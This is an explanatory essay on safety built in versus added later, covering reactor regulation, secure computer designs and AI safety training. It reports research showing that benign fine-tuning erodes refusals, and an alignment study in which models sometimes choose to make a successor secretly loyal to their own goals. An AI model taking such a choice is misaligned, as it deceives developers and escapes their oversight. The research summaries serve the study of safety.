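In 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. American regulators then required better instruments, control rooms and operator training at existing plants. After Fukushima, they required portable pumps and generators, gauges in the pools that hold used fuel, and stronger vents on some older reactors. Portable pumps provide another source of cooling when the installed equipment fails, though they don't make a plant passive.

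Good figures for the cost of these changes are scarce. *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017), from the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of heavy regulation, put the cost of regulation at $60 million a year per plant, with many of the newest burdens dating from 2012. That figure covers all regulation, so it is far too high as an estimate for the retrofits alone. The paper also found that operating costs rose almost exactly in step with the number of NRC rules, but any two quantities that rise steadily over the years will be closely correlated.

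Since 1985 the NRC has had a rule on when it may impose a retrofit, or "backfit". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting*, a change must substantially increase protection, and the benefit must justify the cost. But the NRC does not have to weigh costs when it enforces an existing requirement, or when a plant needs the change to provide "adequate protection" to the public. A court struck down the first version of the rule in 1987 because it was unclear about the adequate-protection exception, and a 1989 ruling upheld the revised version.

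The rule protects owners from repeated small demands. A mid-1980s audit by GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, had recommended that NRC staff stop imposing new requirements without a documented analysis.

But a cost test makes it hard to improve a plant that already looks safe. Suppose a retrofit costs $20 million and halves the chance of a meltdown, the plant has 20 years left to run, and a meltdown would cost $100 billion. If the chance is 5 in 100,000 a year, the expected saving is

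0.000025 × 20 × $100 billion = $50 million

and the retrofit passes. If the chance is 5 in 10 million a year, the saving is $500,000 and it fails. That is sensible if the lower figure is right. If it is wrong, the same mistake that hid the danger will also block the repair.

### Calculated risk and experience

These two rates are roughly what engineers calculate for older plants and for the AP1000. A hearing exhibit at the NRC, *Core Damage Frequency (CDF)* (2011), lists 5.09 in 10 million a year for the AP1000, and Westinghouse's *Nuclear Safety* puts its rate at a hundredth of that for plants now operating. For a world with 400 reactors, the difference is large:

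400 × 0.00005 = 0.02 a year, or one damaged core in 50 years

400 × 0.0000005 = 0.0002 a year, or one in 5,000 years

Engineers calculate these figures partly with fault trees, and the figures omit some risks. The AP1000 document's figure of 2.41 in 10 million excludes earthquakes, fires and floods, which the document treats separately. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry, complained that such studies assume plants always obey safety rules, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. The studies also assumed that plants had no design faults and that ageing did no damage.

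The observed rate is higher. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 5 in 100,000 would imply about one serious accident. There have been at least three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three cores melted. If the calculated rate applied to every reactor, the chance of three or more would be about 8 percent. This is a reason to suspect that the true average was higher, though it doesn't refute the calculation, especially since Chernobyl was a very different type of reactor.

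The AP1000 has hardly any operating experience to compare with its estimated accident rate. Six of the reactors have run for a total of about 40 reactor-years without core damage. By a standard statistical rule, that shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 3/40, or about one accident per 13 reactor-years. Confirming the estimate of 5 in 10 million per reactor-year the same way would take 6 million reactor-years, so it will rest on engineering analysis for as long as anyone operates the design.

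### Weak forces and new hazards

Convection is a gentle force. If the cold side of a loop is 50 kilograms per cubic metre denser than the hot side, and the loop is 10 metres tall, the pressure that drives the water is

50 × 9.8 × 10 = 4,900 pascals

which is about a twentieth of atmospheric pressure. A reactor's main pumps produce several atmospheres. A pocket of gas or a partly blocked pipe that a pump would overcome could therefore stop a passive system. In the AP1000 analysis, the single failure that contributes most to the risk is a plugged strainer on the emergency water tank. The rate of core damage would also rise 31-fold if five standby systems that don't count as safety equipment, including the diesel generators, were all unavailable. It would still be only 7.4 in a million, well within the NRC's goal of 1 in 10,000.

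WENRA's *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018), a report by European regulators, concludes that owners may need to give specific justifications for passive systems. Planchon and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that engineers can test passive shutdown on a real reactor at full power. But an operator can't easily repeat that test after every refuelling, and a strainer that was clean during the test may be blocked ten years later.

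Changing the coolant also brings new dangers. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. Graphite can corrode or burn if air gets into a hot core, and GRS notes that water leaking in would speed up the nuclear chain reaction. The HTR-PM has no pressure-tight containment and relies mainly on the coatings of its fuel particles to hold in radioactive material. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2021 that most of these designs were not clearly safer than water-cooled reactors and that money would be better spent improving water-cooled ones.

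Their designers have addressed some of these hazards. The HTR-PM's steam generator sits lower than the reactor, so leaking water tends to stay out of the core, and according to GRS a serious inflow of air would require two leaks at once. The AP1000 avoids these hazards entirely because it is cooled by ordinary water. Lyman's objection is therefore much stronger against new coolants than against passive cooling in general.

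### Decades of practice first

Westinghouse credits the AP1000 with "60 years of operational lessons-learned". EBR-II had run for about two decades before its famous tests, and the HTR-PM follows a line of experimental reactors that began in Germany in the 1960s. These reactors are better evidence for waiting than LeCun's turbojet, because engineers produced safer designs after long experience with earlier ones.

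But physicists knew about the hazard before experience revealed it, because they had worked out the formula for decay heat in the 1940s. Engineers learned from experience, including meltdowns, how pumps, valves and operators fail. TRIGA went from first design meeting to working reactor in less than two years because its designers made safety a requirement and kept the reactor small. Nobody could have built an AP1000 in 1958, but before ordering hundreds of large plants, utilities could have built smaller ones or demanded designs that gave operators more time to respond.

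The better designs have also done little to make existing reactors safer. After Three Mile Island, the NRC said it expected new designs to be safer than old ones, but American utilities ordered almost no new plants for the next three decades.

### Licensing and construction in 2026

Four of the six working AP1000s are in China, where they entered service in 2018 and early 2019. The other two, in Georgia, were finished in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. A simpler safety system has therefore not yet made American plants cheap. The HTR-PM has been in commercial operation since December 2023, and its developers have begun projects to supply steam to China's petrochemical industry.

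A US executive order in May 2025 directed the NRC to license reactors faster. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). On October 22 it completed a narrower rule that lets companies support a commercial application with test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the military. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still identify any differences from the demonstration reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

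That condition matters a good deal for passive designs. A small demonstration reactor can lose its decay heat through its walls far more easily than a large commercial one, so a successful test of the small reactor may prove little about the large one.

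## Secure designs that lost to simpler rivals

Water-cooled reactors became hard to displace partly because utilities had already built so many of them. Computer makers have faced the same kind of competition, and several products designed with strong security from the start lost to much less secure ones.

In most of these cases, a high price, a late start or bad engineering explains the defeat better than the security does. But security rarely won many customers either. The secure designs that succeeded mostly had an owner who could impose them on every user, or a buyer who insisted on proof. This matters for the argument for waiting, which assumes that people will use a safer kind of AI once it exists.

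### Multics and Unix

MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began work on an operating system called Multics in the mid-1960s. An operating system is the software that allocates a computer's memory and runs its other programs. Multics was for a large machine with many users, some of whom might be rivals, so its designers made security a main goal from the start.

The Multics designers divided the software into eight protection rings. Ring 0 contained the core of the system, and ordinary programs ran in ring 4. A program could call on a more privileged ring only through approved entry points called gates.

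Multics also had almost no buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. If a program written in PL/I, the main language of Multics, copies a 20-character name into a space for 12, it cuts the name off at 12 characters. In C, the language of Unix, a careless copy writes all 20 and overwrites whatever is stored next.

Two US Air Force officers who had previously worked on Multics broke into it despite its secure design. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 report on the exercise, which took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. Learning to impersonate any other user took 15 of those hours. One flaw came from a change engineers had made to the hardware after installation, which let a program skip the check on whether it was allowed to read or write a piece of memory. The officers also planted a harmless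 back door in the development copy at MIT. The manufacturer, Honeywell, shipped it to the Pentagon, and nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, even though the report hinted at it.

Multics was not secure against a determined attacker, but the officers still judged it much better than its competitors because its orderly structure made a thorough review possible. They recommended rebuilding it around a security kernel, a core small enough to prove correct. The Air Force stopped paying for that work in 1976. Honeywell added other protections, and in 1985 Multics earned a B2, one of the higher grades in the US government's security ratings. Honeywell stopped developing it the same year.

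Unix had won by then. Bell Labs had left the Multics project in 1969 because it was late and expensive, and two of its researchers, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, wrote a much smaller system. They reported in 1974 that Unix could run on hardware costing as little as $40,000, while a Multics machine cost millions. Unix borrowed many ideas from Multics but not the rings. Karger and Schell add that the makers of small computers thought security mattered less on a machine with one or a few users. Like the assumption that industrial controllers would stay isolated, this one failed once the machines joined a network.

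### Intel's capability computer

A capability is a reference to something in a computer, such as a block of memory, that also carries permission to use it. It is like a hotel key card that opens one room and that the guest can't alter to open another. On an ordinary computer, a memory address is just a number, so a faulty program can add 1,000 to it and read whatever is stored there. A capability computer prevents this by not letting programs make up references.

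Intel started work on such a processor, the iAPX 432, in 1975. It checked every use of memory to make sure the program stayed inside the right object and had permission to read or write it. Progress was slow, so Intel quickly designed a simpler chip to sell in the meantime, according to *The complex history of the Intel i960 RISC processor* (2023). That stopgap, the 8086 of 1978, began the line of processors that most personal computers still use. The 432 came out in 1981, years late, and hardly sold.

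The chip took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer, to run small test programs. Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues (1985), in *Instruction Sets and Beyond*, simulated the chip cycle by cycle and found that most of the causes had nothing to do with its protection checks. The compiler, which translates programs into the chip's instructions, did almost nothing to make those instructions efficient. The chip also had no fast local storage for data, so it spent 25 to 40 percent of its time waiting for memory. Protection did slow the chip somewhat, because it built a new protected environment for every procedure call, needed or not. Skipping this step where it was unnecessary would have made one test run 20 percent faster.

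Colwell's group estimated that even with the mistakes corrected, the 432's object-based style would have slowed it by a factor of two to three, as Smotherman, in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, reports. If the total slowdown was 15 and that style accounted for 2.5, everything else accounted for

15 / 2.5 = 6

A recent experiment also suggests that the compiler slowed the 432. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) describes a hobbyist's hand-written 432 program for computing 2,048 digits of pi, a task that took an 8086 2.5 times as long. Long arithmetic probably suits the 432 better than most work would, so the result may not hold for other programs. Colwell wrote that the 432 was slow "because it got some basic things wrong". His explanation is persuasive, but even without those mistakes, a processor running at less than half speed would have been hard to sell.

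### Digital's secure VAX

The Digital Equipment Corporation avoided one of Intel's problems, the need for customers to get new software. In the 1980s it built a virtual machine monitor, a program that divides one computer into several simulated ones, for its VAX minicomputers. Each simulated VAX could run one of Digital's existing operating systems, and the monitor separated secret work from unclassified work. Digital was aiming for A1, the highest grade in the US Defense Department's security criteria, known as the Orange Book. An A1 grade required a mathematical specification of the design.

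Karger and Schell regard the VAX/SVS project as proof that a full commercial system could run on a high-assurance kernel and still run its old applications well. But Digital cancelled it in 1990, after nearly a decade of work and before selling it, because the company expected too few sales. Export controls on systems with such high security ratings further reduced the market. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) returned to the project two decades later.

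Part of the problem was that companies took the financial risk. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) explains that the US government moved from paying for secure systems to evaluating commercial products. A company could therefore spend years meeting the government's criteria with no promise that the government would buy the result.

### X.400 mail

X.400, an email standard, is a weaker example than people sometimes suppose. International telephone authorities published it in 1984, two years after SMTP, and signatures, encryption and proof of delivery came only with a 1988 revision. SMTP had none of these features, and engineers spent decades adding sender checks to it.

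X.400's security was added late and was optional, and many suppliers left it out. The standard was also complicated, the software was expensive, and an address could require a country, a service provider, an organisation and a surname, each with its own label. SMTP was free, used short addresses and already connected the universities. X.400 could easily have lost even without any security in it. It is still used in military and aviation messaging, and websites today use X.509, the certificate format developed for its companion directory standard, for encryption.

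### Worse is better

The programmer Richard Gabriel argued in *The Rise of Worse is Better*, from a 1990 talk, that simple and incomplete software tends to beat software that does everything properly. His example was an operating system that is interrupted while carrying out a long task for a program. MIT's system, ITS, backed out of the task and put the program in a state from which it could resume. Unix sometimes returned an error code instead, and every programmer had to remember to check for it and try again.

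The Unix solution made the operating system simpler but every program on it slightly harder to write correctly. A simple system is easy to move to another computer, and Gabriel pointed out that Unix and C ran well even on the less powerful half of computers. People then improved them until they did perhaps 90 percent of what the better design would have done. Meanwhile, programmers had learned "to sacrifice some safety, convenience, and hassle" for speed.

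This explains Unix's victory better than security does. Unix beat a secure rival, but it also beat ITS, which disappeared even though it had hardly any security and for years didn't ask for passwords.

Many features improved as promised, but memory safety did not. C programs still have buffer overflows, because changing the language to prevent them would break a huge amount of existing code. Gabriel did require the first version to be "basically good", but a design can be good enough to spread and still lack something nobody can add later. He attacked the idea under a pseudonym, then rebutted his own attack, and wrote on his website, Dreamsongs, that he "still can't decide".

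### What buyers can see

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, blamed incentives in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). An operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it and write programs for it, and switching to another is expensive, so the company that gets ahead early tends to take most of the market. It is therefore rational to ship a product now and fix it by version 3. Compulsory security also annoys the application developers whom the seller most needs to attract.

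Buyers also can't tell which product is secure. Anderson illustrated this with an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000.

The VAX monitor's case suggests that an official rating doesn't solve this, because buyers' inability to see quality isn't the only problem. An A1 rating would have shown the monitor's security to the very buyers who had asked for it, yet Digital still expected few sales. Anderson noticed a further problem with later rating schemes, in which the seller paid the evaluator and could shop around for a lenient one, whereas government evaluators had done the Orange Book tests for their own use.

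His account fits personal computers best, because they had both a network of developers and a race to market. It fits Multics less well, since price alone kept most buyers away. Karger and Schell describe a stalemate in which suppliers said that customers wouldn't pay for strong security, and customers said that nobody had offered them a mainstream product with it. Their statements can't settle which side was right, and neither can the sales figures, which, as with Ford's safety package of 1956, reflect people's opinion of the rest of the product as well as the safeguard.

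Anderson also showed why patching doesn't make up for a weak design. Suppose a product has a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only

10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 percent

(Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which seems to be an arithmetic error. Correcting it strengthens his case.) One solution is to make the security-critical part so small that the defender can find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that any large platform would do this soon, because it would make developers' work harder.

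### The iPhone and seL4

Apple did make work harder for developers, and it sold more than a billion iPhones. The first model, in 2007, had no app store, and its built-in programs ran with full control of the phone. When Apple allowed other companies' apps in July 2008, it required them to carry a signature traceable to Apple and confined each one to a sandbox, where it couldn't read another app's data. Apple introduced these restrictions a year after the first sale, when it had sold only about six million phones.

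The rules couldn't break outside developers' iPhone apps because none existed yet. Honeywell had done something similar when it shipped its security improvements to every Multics customer, so that developers had to write programs that worked with them. Karger and Schell contrast this with rival vendors that sold security as an option many developers didn't know existed.

The iPhone shows that a product can succeed with strong built-in security, but not that people will pay for security, since most buyers wanted the touch screen and the apps. Apple had a commercial reason for the signatures too, since they let it control which apps people could install and take a share of the sales. Anderson had written that the real purpose of many security mechanisms was to protect a company's market position, and in Apple's case that motive helped get the protection built.

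The seL4 kernel succeeded in a much smaller market. In 2009, researchers in Australia announced that they had proved its code, about 8,700 lines of C, correct against a mathematical specification, assuming the hardware works properly. They spent roughly two person-years designing and writing the kernel and 11 on the proof, not counting the tools. In a later DARPA project, professional hackers got control of one part of a helicopter drone's software but could not reach the flight controls from there. The kernel is used in defence and other fields where failure has serious consequences. GEMSOS, an earlier A1-rated kernel, found a similar niche managing secure network connections.

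A single owner is not enough, since Intel owned every part of the 432 and Digital controlled the VAX. Apple's product was also attractive for other reasons, and seL4's customers could name a specific disaster they wanted to prevent.

### Capabilities again

*Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010) proposed reviving capabilities, which general-purpose computers had used relatively little. That research produced CHERI, a set of additions to existing processor designs. Under CHERI, an address carries the limits of the memory it refers to and a list of permissions. A hidden tag marks the address as genuine and disappears if a program tampers with the address. A program that tries to write a 13th character into a space for 12 stops with an error.

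CHERI's designers made it compatible with existing software, which the 432 was not. Programmers can usually recompile C programs for CHERI with few changes, and they have adapted millions of lines this way, according to the CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge. Addresses take up twice as much space, so programs use somewhat more memory and run somewhat slower.

After more than 15 years of research, CHERI is only now entering the market. SCI Semiconductor's first chips were on their way back from the factory in November 2025, and the company planned mass production for 2026, according to CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025). Microsoft published an account of its use of the technology in May 2026, and the British government has put £21 million into bringing it to market. The standard version for RISC-V, an open processor design, is still unfinished. *CHERI Adoption*, a summary of a 2026 survey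 by the CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology, lists "limited commercial demand" and a shortage of production chips among the main barriers. The Alliance also names regulation as a way to stimulate the industry.

CHERI also has a simpler rival, memory tagging, which Apple's 2025 iPhones use. Tagging gives each small block of memory one of a few labels and stops a program that uses an address whose label doesn't match the block's. Two blocks can have the same label by chance, so tagging misses some errors that CHERI would catch. But it requires less change than CHERI and is already in millions of phones.

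### A safer AI that arrives late

LeCun's planners and Bengio's Scientist AI would have to compete with language models that already have customers, tools and trained staff. They have one advantage over Multics, because many programs only send a language model text and receive text back, so a customer can often switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code. A safer system that accepted the same requests could take over quickly, but one that needed different inputs, or couldn't do half the tasks, would be in a position closer to the 432's.

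Price is harder to get around, because customers don't bear all the harm. Suppose an ordinary AI agent costs $1.00 per task, and one task in 10,000 causes $5,000 of damage, of which $1,000 falls on the customer. A safer agent prevents the damage and costs $1.30. The expected saving per task is

to the customer: $1,000 / 10,000 = $0.10

to everyone: $5,000 / 10,000 = $0.50

The safer agent is worth its extra 30 cents to society but not to the customer, who will buy the ordinary one. Making customers or developers pay the whole $5,000 would change that decision, and so would a rule requiring the safeguard. The developers who run the leading models on their own computers could also give customers no choice, as Apple did, though customers who dislike that can go to a competitor or download a model.

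LawZero plans to sell its first guardrail as an addition to other companies' models, so it doesn't need to win the whole market. Digital took a similar approach when it ran its old operating systems on top of a secure monitor, but the project failed despite that compatibility. LawZero depends less on sales than Digital did, because governments and philanthropists are paying for the development.

These cases can't show how often secure designs lose, because people remember Multics and the 432 for their ambition and failure. Most computer products of the 1970s and 1980s disappeared, including many with almost no security. A fair test would compare the survival of secure and insecure products of similar price, speed and launch date. An AI company could run a better test by offering the same model with and without a costly safeguard and recording how much of a price difference customers accept.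 CHERI may provide some evidence sooner. If its chips become nearly as fast and cheap as ordinary ones and manufacturers still don't want them, a bad compiler can't be the reason.

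## Whether AI safety training is a retrofit or part of the design

Most of the safeguards described so far are easy to classify. Multics had its protection rings from the start, and Hyundai's anti-theft software came after millions of cars were on the road. A chatbot's refusals are harder to classify, because developers train the model to refuse after it can already write fluently but before any customer has used it.

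Safety training takes place before a model is released, so by that measure it is part of the design. But in small models, later training on harmless material can undo much of it, which is a weakness typical of retrofits. Safeguards that researchers put into pretraining have held up better, though it is unclear how much of this is due to starting early and how much to using far more safety material.

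### Three readings

People who call post-training a retrofit point out that developers teach the model to refuse only after pretraining, which has traditionally taken nearly all the computing power. Williams-King and colleagues had this in mind when they compared fine-tuning with security fixes for internet routing.

Others see post-training as an ordinary production step. A cutler forges a knife and then hardens the blade with heat, and nobody calls the hardening a retrofit, because the soft blade was never for sale. A pretrained model isn't a finished chatbot either. (A hardened blade goes soft again if somebody overheats it on a grinding wheel, so the comparison fits better than a developer might like.)

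Or the answer may depend on when one starts measuring, as it did with the microwave oven. This reading fits the definitions best, but it doesn't show how well the safeguard will work. The retrofits to routing and to industrial controllers left gaps, and owners could skip the retrofits or switch them off. Researchers can test a language model for similar faults whether they call its safety training a retrofit or part of the design.

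### How preference training works

Preference training usually comes after the model has learned to imitate examples of good answers. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank several answers to the same request. It then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that agreed with the rankings. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

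P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a chance of 88 percent.

The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started, since it might otherwise learn to write strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. In theory, the best balance between score and penalty is

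new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a pretrained model would comply with a harmful request 90 percent of the time and refuse 10 percent of the time. A refusal scores 5 points more than compliance, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e⁵, or about 148, raising them from 1:9 to about 16:1. The model now refuses 94 percent of the time, but it can still comply. Its original tendency also still affects the result, because a model more likely to comply before training would refuse less often afterward.

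### What post-training costs

InstructGPT was cheap to train. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues gave the computing cost in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that does a million billion calculations a second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3, the model underneath, had taken 3,640. Imitating good answers took 4.9 and preference training took 60, which together come to

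64.9 / 3,640 ≈ 1.8 percent

Post-training had a large effect for the computing it required. People preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Post-training has since become a much bigger part of the work at some companies. For its V3 model of late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 0.2 percent as much computing time on post-training as on pretraining. For V3.2, a year later, it reported more than 10 percent. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts, using about as much computing power as pretraining.

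Shares for 2026 are harder to find. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. For the larger model, 43.8 percent of that went to generating the model's attempts, 43.5 percent to updating its weights and 12.7 percent to grading. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training its existing K3 model with "substantially larger post-training compute", according to its Kimi blog.

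Post-training in general is therefore no longer a cheap late addition, though the safety part may still be. Most of the new spending seems to go to coding, reasoning and long tasks, and learning to write better software doesn't necessarily make a model behave better.

### Safety in the first few words

Post-trained models usually refuse plain harmful requests, but the refusal can be shallow. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of a reply. A model that has begun "I'm sorry" will nearly always go on to refuse. The training makes that opening much more likely but has less effect on what the model writes after a different opening.

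An invented example shows why a test can miss this. The chance of a harmful reply is the chance of a compliant opening times the chance that harmful text follows it. If safety training cuts the first from 90 to 1 percent and leaves the second at 90 percent, the result is

0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

or less than 1 percent, which looks excellent. But if some later change raises the chance of a compliant opening to 20 percent, the model gives a harmful reply 18 percent of the time.

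Fine-tuning on harmless data can be such a change. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models ordinary safety post-training, then briefly trained them on school maths problems. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests a model complies with, averaged over four sets of requests.

| Model size (weights) | Before the maths training | After it |
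|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 billion | 0.6% | 18.7% |
| 8 billion | 0.5% | 16.7% |

Nothing in the maths problems encouraged harm. A company could weaken a model's refusals in this way without noticing, much as a contractor could expose a pumping station by fitting a modem.

How serious this is depends on who controls the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repeat the safety tests after every change and can refuse to let customers fine-tune it. If the model can be downloaded, the developer can't control what others do to it afterward.

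### Putting safety into pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to make refusals harder to erode by changing the text a model learns from in the first place. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights and used two automatic classifiers to score web text from 0, for harmless, to 5. They then treated the text according to its score:

- Another model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3, adding context about why the subject is sensitive. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
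- Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which somebody asks for something harmful and meets with a reasoned refusal. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles on the ethics involved.
- A special warning tag, scattered through harmful passages, taught the model to associate such text with the tag. When the model later writes an answer, a program can discard the drafts most likely to lead to the tag.

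All the models then had the same kind of safety post-training, followed by fine-tuning on maths problems. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With the ethics articles as well | 20.0% |
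| With warning tags as well | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues report a best result of 8.4 percent. The second row is surprising because removing all the harmful text made the model less safe. They think a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This finding counts against the simplest form of designed-in safety, which is to keep dangerous material out of the training data.

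They also tried adding the tags only in post-training. After the maths problems, that model complied with about 30 percent of harmful requests, nearly four times as many as the model that had learned the tags in pretraining. But the experiment can't separate the effect of teaching the tags early from the effect of teaching them many more times, because the rewritten pretraining text alone came to about 100 billion tokens and post-training sets are tiny by comparison.

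### When to start

Sam and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, varied when they added the rewritten text, refusals and tags. They added them after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the 600 billion training tokens, or not at all. Before these additions, the models were trained only on harmless text.

The best time to introduce the safety material depended on how the model would be used. When the model wrote its answers normally, starting after 20 to 60 percent of pretraining usually made it safest, and starting after about 20 percent held up best after fine-tuning on maths. When a program used the warning tags to discard risky drafts, starting at 0 percent was best. Models that never saw the safety material were the least safe before post-training.

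Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn ordinary language and facts before it can benefit from lessons about harm, whereas the tags work better the longer the model has trained with them. Both explanations are guesses so far. A model that started later also saw less safety material in total, which would normally be a disadvantage, so the good results for later starts are hard to explain by quantity alone.

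Even the model that started safety training late, at 60 percent, did so long before post-training, and it had been trained only on filtered text until then. The study is evidence against the rule that earliest is always best, but it doesn't show that developers can leave safety until the end.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether models behave well when nobody has asked for anything harmful, which is a different problem from refusing a request for a dangerous recipe. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. The researchers suspected that a model told "You are an AI assistant" might use that writing to infer how such an assistant behaves.

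Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). They then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

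The invented documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers left the other situations out of the documents to test whether the lesson would carry over to them.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
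| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, as it had for Maini and colleagues. The effect persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories then made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding the stories lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

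But the good stories achieved most of their benefit even when they were added after pretraining. In one version, the researchers took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from stories of good behaviour. After post-training, it made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had read about ten times as many stories throughout pretraining. This is close to a retrofit, since the base model was already complete.

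The study didn't fairly test whether post-training could have the same effect. Its post-training data contained 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens in total, but only 150,000 of the conversations dealt with safety. Those were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, not about how an AI system should behave when it has power. Post-training that covered the same situations as the stories might have closed much of the gap.

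### What filtering misses

A developer might still prefer removing a dangerous skill to teaching a model when not to use it, but two results from 2026 show how hard removal is.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, invented a set of medical facts so that they could control everything a very small model read. They kept ordinary side-effect statements, such as that a certain drug causes heart failure, but removed every text that answered the question of which drug to use to cause it. The model still worked out the answers, and after harmless fine-tuning it complied with 43 percent of harmful requests. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought that figure close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary medical questions fell from 73 to 54 percent.

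Their own remedy was to insert a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage of the training text, so that the model learned to judge its text as it wrote. That cut the figure to 2 percent with no loss of accuracy. They also tried the method on real web text, and the resulting model, with 1.7 billion weights, resisted attacks better than the model from *Safety Pretraining*. A model that monitors its own text has something like the microwave oven's interlock monitor, but it learns to do so from examples and can make mistakes.

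Moonshot's experience involves a far larger model, with nearly 3 trillion weights. The company found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training went on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before releasing the model, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

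Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The older K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, a version of the new model trained without the removal of hacking skills solved 90.5 percent, and the released model solved 81 percent. The removal therefore took away 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new training would have added, or about a sixth. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as fixing one, so good coding data probably accounts for most of the remaining gain.

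Moonshot removed some capability that legitimate security researchers would have wanted, and still released a strong hacking tool. The removal came late relative to K3's pretraining but just in time for K3.1 Pro's release. That timing was sensible because release is a developer's last chance to change every copy of an open model.

The case also shows a limit of pretraining safeguards. Much of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability came from later training, so a filter applied only to the pretraining text would have missed it.

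### Copying safety from one model to another

If early safety training works better, a developer with an ordinary finished model seems to be stuck with that model, because pretraining again is very expensive. Shang and colleagues looked for a way around this by using the safety-pretrained model of Maini and colleagues as a teacher and trying to transfer its resistance to erosion to ordinary models, the students.

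The student writes a reply to a prompt. At each token, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The penalty for a mismatch at one token is

D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

where *p* is the student's probability for a token, *q* is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. Suppose there are only two, one that begins to comply and one that begins to refuse. If the student gives them 60 and 40 percent and the teacher 2 and 98, the penalty is 1.68. If the student moves to 10 and 90 percent, it drops to 0.08.

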